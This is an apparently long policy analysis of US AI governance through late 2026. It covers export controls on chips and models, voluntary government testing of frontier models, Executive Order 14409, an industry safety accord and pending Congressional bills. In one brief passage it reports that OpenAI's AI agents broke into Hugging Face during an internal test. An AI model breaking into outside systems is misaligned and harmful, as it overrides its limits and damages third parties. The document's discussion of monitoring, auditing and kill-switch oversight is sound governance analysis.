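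Officials have also used export controls against a developer. In 2025, Anthropic had asked for restrictions on exporting "certain model weights". In June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked its powers over exports to take two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market in every country, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026). Smith complained that companies now faced "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He had asked for a simpler rule on chips, and the government withdrew the existing one before it had a replacement.

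### A refusal that was not one

Dinesh uses chip exports as his main example of the limits of industry influence. He writes that Google, OpenAI and Meta "all advocate against" the Action Plan's stronger enforcement, and concludes that the White House put national security ahead of their wishes. If he is right, the government turned down all three companies on this issue.

His own summary of the requests does not support this. Google complained about the burdens of the diffusion rule, OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier, and Meta wanted an exemption for open models. None of these is an objection to catching smugglers. Google had asked for better counter-smuggling tools, and OpenAI wanted stricter treatment of countries that let chips leak. Both companies objected to how many countries the rule restricted, a separate issue from how strictly the government enforces its restrictions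 on China.

The rule was also no longer in force in practice. The administration had announced in May, ten weeks before it published the plan, that it was rescinding the rule. Dinesh compares the March letters only with the July text, so he misses this decision, which had already met Google's complaint and much of OpenAI's.

### Whose requests the government met

The table codes the requests by what the government had done by late 2026. Nvidia is in the last row for comparison.

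| Request | Who asked | What followed | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish the country caps | OpenAI, Microsoft | The bureau stopped enforcing the rule | Granted |
| Ease the burden on cloud providers | Google | The same | Granted |
| Keep the tiers but put more countries in the first | OpenAI | Restrictions eased, but the tiers went too | Partly granted |
| Keep the security standards for data centres | Microsoft | Guidance in place of the rule | Partly granted |
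| Lower the 1,700-chip limit | Anthropic | The limit lapsed with the rule | Refused |
| Require agreements against smuggling | Anthropic | Promises from some countries, but no general requirement | Partly granted |
| Control the H20 | Anthropic | A licence requirement that officials soon relaxed | Refused |
| Strengthen the bureau's enforcement | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | A recommendation in the Action Plan | Partly granted |
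| Exempt open weights | Meta | The rule already did | Granted |
| Allow chip sales to China | Nvidia | H20 licences, then H200 licences | Granted |

If one company asks for tighter controls, a second for no change and a third for looser ones, officials who ignore all three will still do what one of them wanted. A critic can then credit that company with influence. The successes of Google and Microsoft are therefore not evidence that developers as a group shaped the policy. Anthropic, which David Sacks accused of regulatory capture that October, is the only one of the five developers that had no request granted in full.

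The match on enforcement is even less informative, because so many others asked for the same thing. According to Just Security, most of the submitters it compared wanted a stronger bureau. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* lists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce among the supporters.

Foreign governments' interests and US officials' own plans explain the withdrawal of the diffusion rule at least as well as the developers' letters do. Smith wrote that leaders of countries such as Poland were asking why the rule put them in the second tier, and the bureau gave the same diplomatic problem as a reason for dropping it. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement and went on to the United Arab Emirates that week. Both countries were in Tier 2 and wanted American chips, and both announced large AI deals during the trip. The Emirates also promised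 to bring its rules against reselling American technology closer to Washington's. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that a replacement might become part of tariff negotiations, which would let officials use access to chips as a bargaining tool. The administration had also already been removing Biden's AI policies since January.

The sales to China are the best test because the companies' requests conflicted there. Anthropic asked for a ban on the H20 by name, and OpenAI suggested controls that would have covered it. Neither Google nor Microsoft asked for sales to China. Officials sided with Nvidia, and Huang's months of lobbying explain the H200 decision better than anything a developer did. But Nvidia had also lobbied before April 2025, when the government restricted the H20 anyway. By July, China had limited its exports of rare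 earths, the metals American manufacturers need for magnets, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the H20 sales were part of the deal to restore the supply.

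## Voluntary testing: the safety-institute agreements and what followed

The developers disagreed about chips but mostly agreed on testing. They would let government experts examine their models as long as participation was voluntary. Biden and Trump both accepted those terms in the five arrangements below.

| Arrangement | Who proposed it | What companies give | What the government gives | If a company breaks its word |
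|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments, July 2023 | Biden's White House | Eight promises on testing, security and disclosure | Publicity | No penalty, and nobody monitors |
| Agreements, August 2024 | The institute, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to major models before and after release | Test results and suggested fixes | No penalty, but the institute could publish what it found |
| Agreements, May 2026 | The institute, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Access, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Tests, some in classified settings, and feedback | No penalty, and the institute has stopped publishing |
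| Order 14409, June 2026 | Trump's White House | Up to 30 days' early access to the most capable models | A classified assessment and help in choosing early users | No penalty |
| Accord, September 2026 | Trump's White House, with industry input | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Nothing specific | No penalty; the company's own auditor may tell its board |

### Eight promises to Biden's White House

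In July 2023 the companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models could and could not do, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as early cancer detection. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple the following July.

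The signatories intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. At first the promises applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so they covered nothing on the market, like the compute threshold in Order 14110. When the second group joined, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. They searched for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83% (25 of 30 points), Apple scored 13% (four points), and the average was 53%. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum,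 an industry body for safety research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which does not show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. The distinction matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, because companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret. Meta was one of the 11, but the commitment covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, and Meta had publicly released the weights of its main models.

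The scores therefore measure how well companies documented their conduct and can't show whether the promises changed it. OpenAI, for example, had outsiders test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would run such tests. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future commitments report after about six months on what they did, especially what they would not have done without the commitments.

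Biden's order handled the security of model weights better than the developers' promises did, because it required developers above its threshold to report on that security to the government. When Trump revoked the order, that duty ended and the promises remained.

### The first testing agreements

On 29 August 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would let it examine their major new models before and after release. The 2023 promises had not given any government body such access. The institute would suggest safety improvements, working with its British counterpart. That autumn, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings.

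The American institute could not delay a release or fine a company that withheld a model. Its only sanction was to say publicly that a developer had refused access or had released a model despite a bad result.

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing of models before and after release. The memorandum matters for judging what the developers asked for five months later.

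### What the developers asked Trump to keep

In March 2025 nobody outside the administration knew whether the institute would survive. Biden's officials had created it, and Trump had revoked the order that gave it much of its work. Anthropic asked the White House to keep the institute. The company also wanted the government to make testing compulsory if evidence emerged of critical risks to national security.

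OpenAI wanted a single federal point of contact for companies that volunteered to work with the government. The Commerce Department could run it, perhaps by remaking the AI Safety Institute. In return for volunteering, OpenAI asked for protection from state laws, which it did not get.

The Frontier Model Forum made the third request in its *FMF Response* (2025), dated 14 March, on behalf of five of the six developers, all but xAI. It asked the government to support "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations by government experts", along with test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons. The forum reasoned that the government knows things about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that no company can know. It also wanted American officials to work with foreign testing bodies such as Britain's.

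The forum's letter contains the feedback loop that Yew and Judge describe in their critique of safety evaluations. The forum calls the science of AI safety "still nascent", the word OpenAI used in 2023, and asks for public investment in that science and voluntary tests in the meantime. It mentions no condition under which tests should become compulsory. Anthropic, a forum member, had proposed such a condition in its own letter about a week earlier. The members probably agreed only on what the least willing of them would accept, so trade-body letters are a poor guide to what the most willing member wants.

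All three letters supported the institute, and the White House kept it. But the institute already existed, and keeping a small office is among the easiest requests for a government to grant. The forum also asked officials to continue in line with recent national security memorandums on AI.

### The institute becomes CAISI

Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025 and made the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. OpenAI had asked for almost exactly that three months earlier. Biden's memorandum had already given the institute the same role in nearly the same words, so the match with OpenAI's request is not good evidence of influence, though the company may have helped to persuade Lutnick to keep the role.

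The purpose he chose was newer. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said one benefit was a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition". It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. Five of the six developers had now publicly agreed to testing. Meta was not among the new signatories.

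Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A finished chatbot usually refuses to help with a cyberattack, so testing it shows how well it refuses, not what it could do if a criminal got past the refusals. Experts from other agencies can join the testing through a task force, and some tests can take place in classified settings.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The announcement did not give separate counts for tests before and after release, or mention how often a developer changed a model because of a result. It described the aim as "voluntary product improvements", which leaves developers to decide whether to make changes.

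### Order 14409 and the classified threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its new Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their software before the public could use the model. Trump's officials soon drafted an order that would apply a similar idea to other developers. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due, because he thought the draft "gets in the way" of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

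Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the May draft and the signed order nearly identical. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences in the section on frontier models. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order gives it up to 30. Some industry officials, whom BGR did not name, had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

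The scheme works in four steps, as Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* sets them out:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and a score above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model counts.
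3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use the model to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public could wait longer than that. Some news reports described the period as a wait before public release. Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), for example, did so above a copy of the order.

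*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the institutions it sets up, including a review window run by the government. It wrongly describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release, since CAISI had been doing such tests and had announced three new agreements a month earlier. The order is new in that it puts the NSA, an intelligence agency, at the centre of the process.

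Officials finished Trump's framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). They have not published the threshold, so a developer has to ask whether its model meets it. Biden's threshold was crude, but any company could calculate whether it had passed 10^26 operations.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It also notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, even though partners get a powerful tool before their competitors. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the NSA's assessments and that NIST publish the criteria. Because the government funds these centres,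 they are more independent of industry than a private auditor would be, but they are hardly independent of the Defense Department, which funds many of them.

The order also forbids anyone to read its section on frontier models as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company that declines to take part formally loses nothing, but it would have to consider what else officials might do. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export-control law to pull two Anthropic models from the market, which showed that the government can stop a release without a licensing law. Such informal power gives developers a strong reason to cooperate but none of the protection that a published rule offers.

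### The developers ask for more

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents used an unreleased OpenAI model. Every federal arrangement since 2024 had tied testing to a model's release, so none would necessarily have involved the government before the attack.

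More than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories then signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column. Amodei followed with an essay calling for slower gains in capability. Within days, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported him.

OpenAI had already gone further on the law by calling for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. This was the second time it had asked for a legal duty, after its 2023 request for licensing. Altman was now agreeing to slow down, though sixteen months earlier he had told senators that he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down".

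Congress can pass a mandatory rule. Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law makes that risky, because a court may treat rivals that agree to hold back a product as a cartel. Townhall mentioned an industry petition for an antitrust exemption, called it dubious and hoped the White House's response would put an end to it.

### "Police yourselves"

That response came on 29 September, when Trump invited the companies' leaders to the White House to sign the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

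The companies agreed to monitor their models in training and in use, and to ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", an obvious reference to the summer's attacks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints much of the accord's wording. Each company will have an internal team to check these controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them again, and make a board committee responsible for getting any problems fixed.

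The accord requires each company only to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, although Townhall wrote that the companies had agreed to "embed" evaluators in their laboratories. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators before the signing, and Altman had pledged to match him. An evaluator who works in the laboratory every day may notice a dangerous experiment that one who visits twice a year and mostly reads the company's records could miss.

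The accord also has no common auditor or agreed testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. American companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but a federal regulator inspects those auditors and executives can go to prison for false accounts. An AI company that dislikes its safety auditor's findings can hire a different one. Nothing in the accord limits how fast a company may train or release models, although the developers had just endorsed pacing.

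The signatories wrote in the accord that, as the technology changes, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering doing so. If it did, the companies would have helped write their own legal duties.

### Who controls the testers

The accord gave the institute no role. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, "What role does government testing actually play in that scenario?" He and others worry that companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them, while the position of the government's own testers has been weakening.

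The institute has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At their third-quarter 2026 rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would spend about $14.6 million a year on lobbying. The institute got a new director in April and lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The institute also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

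Around April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and the cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the institute. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior staff to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

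Working close to the president may bring testers more money and get their warnings to someone who can act on them. But it also makes it easier for officials to soften an unwelcome finding about a company whose chief executive has just visited the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, thinks the administration is treating safety as a national security matter that justifies secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

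No longer publishing results may do more damage than losing independence. The agreements contain no penalties, so published results were the main way to embarrass a company into fixing a model. The institute may still be doing excellent work with the five developers, but outsiders can't tell.

### Deadlines and bills, December 2026

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates officials set when they met the accord's signatories on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to set up its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how its controls will work. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but not to judge an audit, because each company can still define its own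 minimum standards.

Congress has more ambitious ideas. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests | What it would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal safety standards; the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |
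| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pacing, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise what the administration does now. That is a journalist's judgement, but the Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic's models supports it. None of the three would override stricter state laws.

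A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, two thousand times the maximum fine for refusing to report under Biden's order. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It might not have covered that attack, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured tests, and OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased model in a test.

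Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a Trump veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and, with 259 House seats, 31 House Republicans. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that there was no consensus on which ideas could pass and that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

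### The requests, coded

| Request | Who asked | What followed by December 2026 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the institute and its tests (2025) | Anthropic | A new name and more agreements | Granted |
| Voluntary tests by government experts (2025) | Frontier Model Forum | Agreements with five of the six developers | Granted |
| One federal point of contact (2025) | OpenAI | CAISI got the title, but now shares the work with the NSA and the White House | Partly granted |
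| Compulsory tests if evidence of critical risk emerges (2025) | Anthropic | Voluntary review under Order 14409 | Refused |
| A review of 14 days (2026) | Unnamed industry officials | 30 days, down from 90 | Partly granted |
| More money for the institute (2026) | OpenAI | Still $10 million a year in November | Refused |
| Mandatory national safety rules (2026) | OpenAI | A voluntary accord | Refused |
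| Outside evaluators (2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Outside auditors, not necessarily embedded | Partly granted |
| A slower pace (2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | No limit on pace | Refused |

How to code Anthropic's conditional request depends on whether its condition had been met. Order 14409 acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", and officials thought Mythos dangerous enough to build a classified test for models like it. That is close to the evidence Anthropic described, but Trump still left the decision to the companies. "Refused" is therefore fair from June 2026 onwards, but not earlier, when the condition had not been met.

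### Avoiding duties or keeping out rivals

The minimising critique explains the record up to the summer of 2026 quite well. Developers asked for testing they could decline, and got it from two administrations that had little else in common. When the White House drafted a voluntary review, some in the industry still wanted the review to be much shorter. The 2025 joint letter left out the one condition that might have led to a duty.

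The critique explains September 2026 less well, because that month OpenAI proposed a legal duty and the administration preferred a voluntary commitment. A defender of the critique can answer that OpenAI was unlikely to get what it asked for, since Trump had spent two years removing rules and his party controlled Congress. On this view, the proposal let OpenAI appear responsible after its own agents had attacked another company, at little risk of being regulated. The same suspicion applies to the 2023 licensing request.

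The suspicion became easier to check after the November elections, because bills with binding duties now have a chance of passing. OpenAI has usually wanted federal rules to replace state ones, and none of the three Commerce Department bills would do that. If OpenAI supports one of them anyway, its September request was probably sincere. If it objects to each because states could go further, it mostly wanted to override state rules. Anthropic has a stronger record, since it asked for compulsory tests in some form in 2025 and again in July 2026, before the pressure of the autumn.

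The entrenchment critique has the opposite difficulty, because the government has made no binding rules on testing. Its supporters have stronger arguments about the details. A secret threshold is easier to handle for a company whose staff already have security clearances and contacts at the NSA. Unwritten criteria for trusted partners could favour the developers' existing customers. An antitrust exemption would let the largest companies agree on how fast to compete, and if everyone slowed down at the same rate, the leader would stay ahead.

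That last point is a reason to be suspicious of pacing, but the companies' positions do not follow their interests as neatly as the critique suggests. Musk endorsed pacing although xAI was behind its competitors. Zuckerberg, whose company was also behind, argued instead for spending most computing power on serving customers. The bills that would bind companies are also poorly suited to keeping start-ups out. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year.
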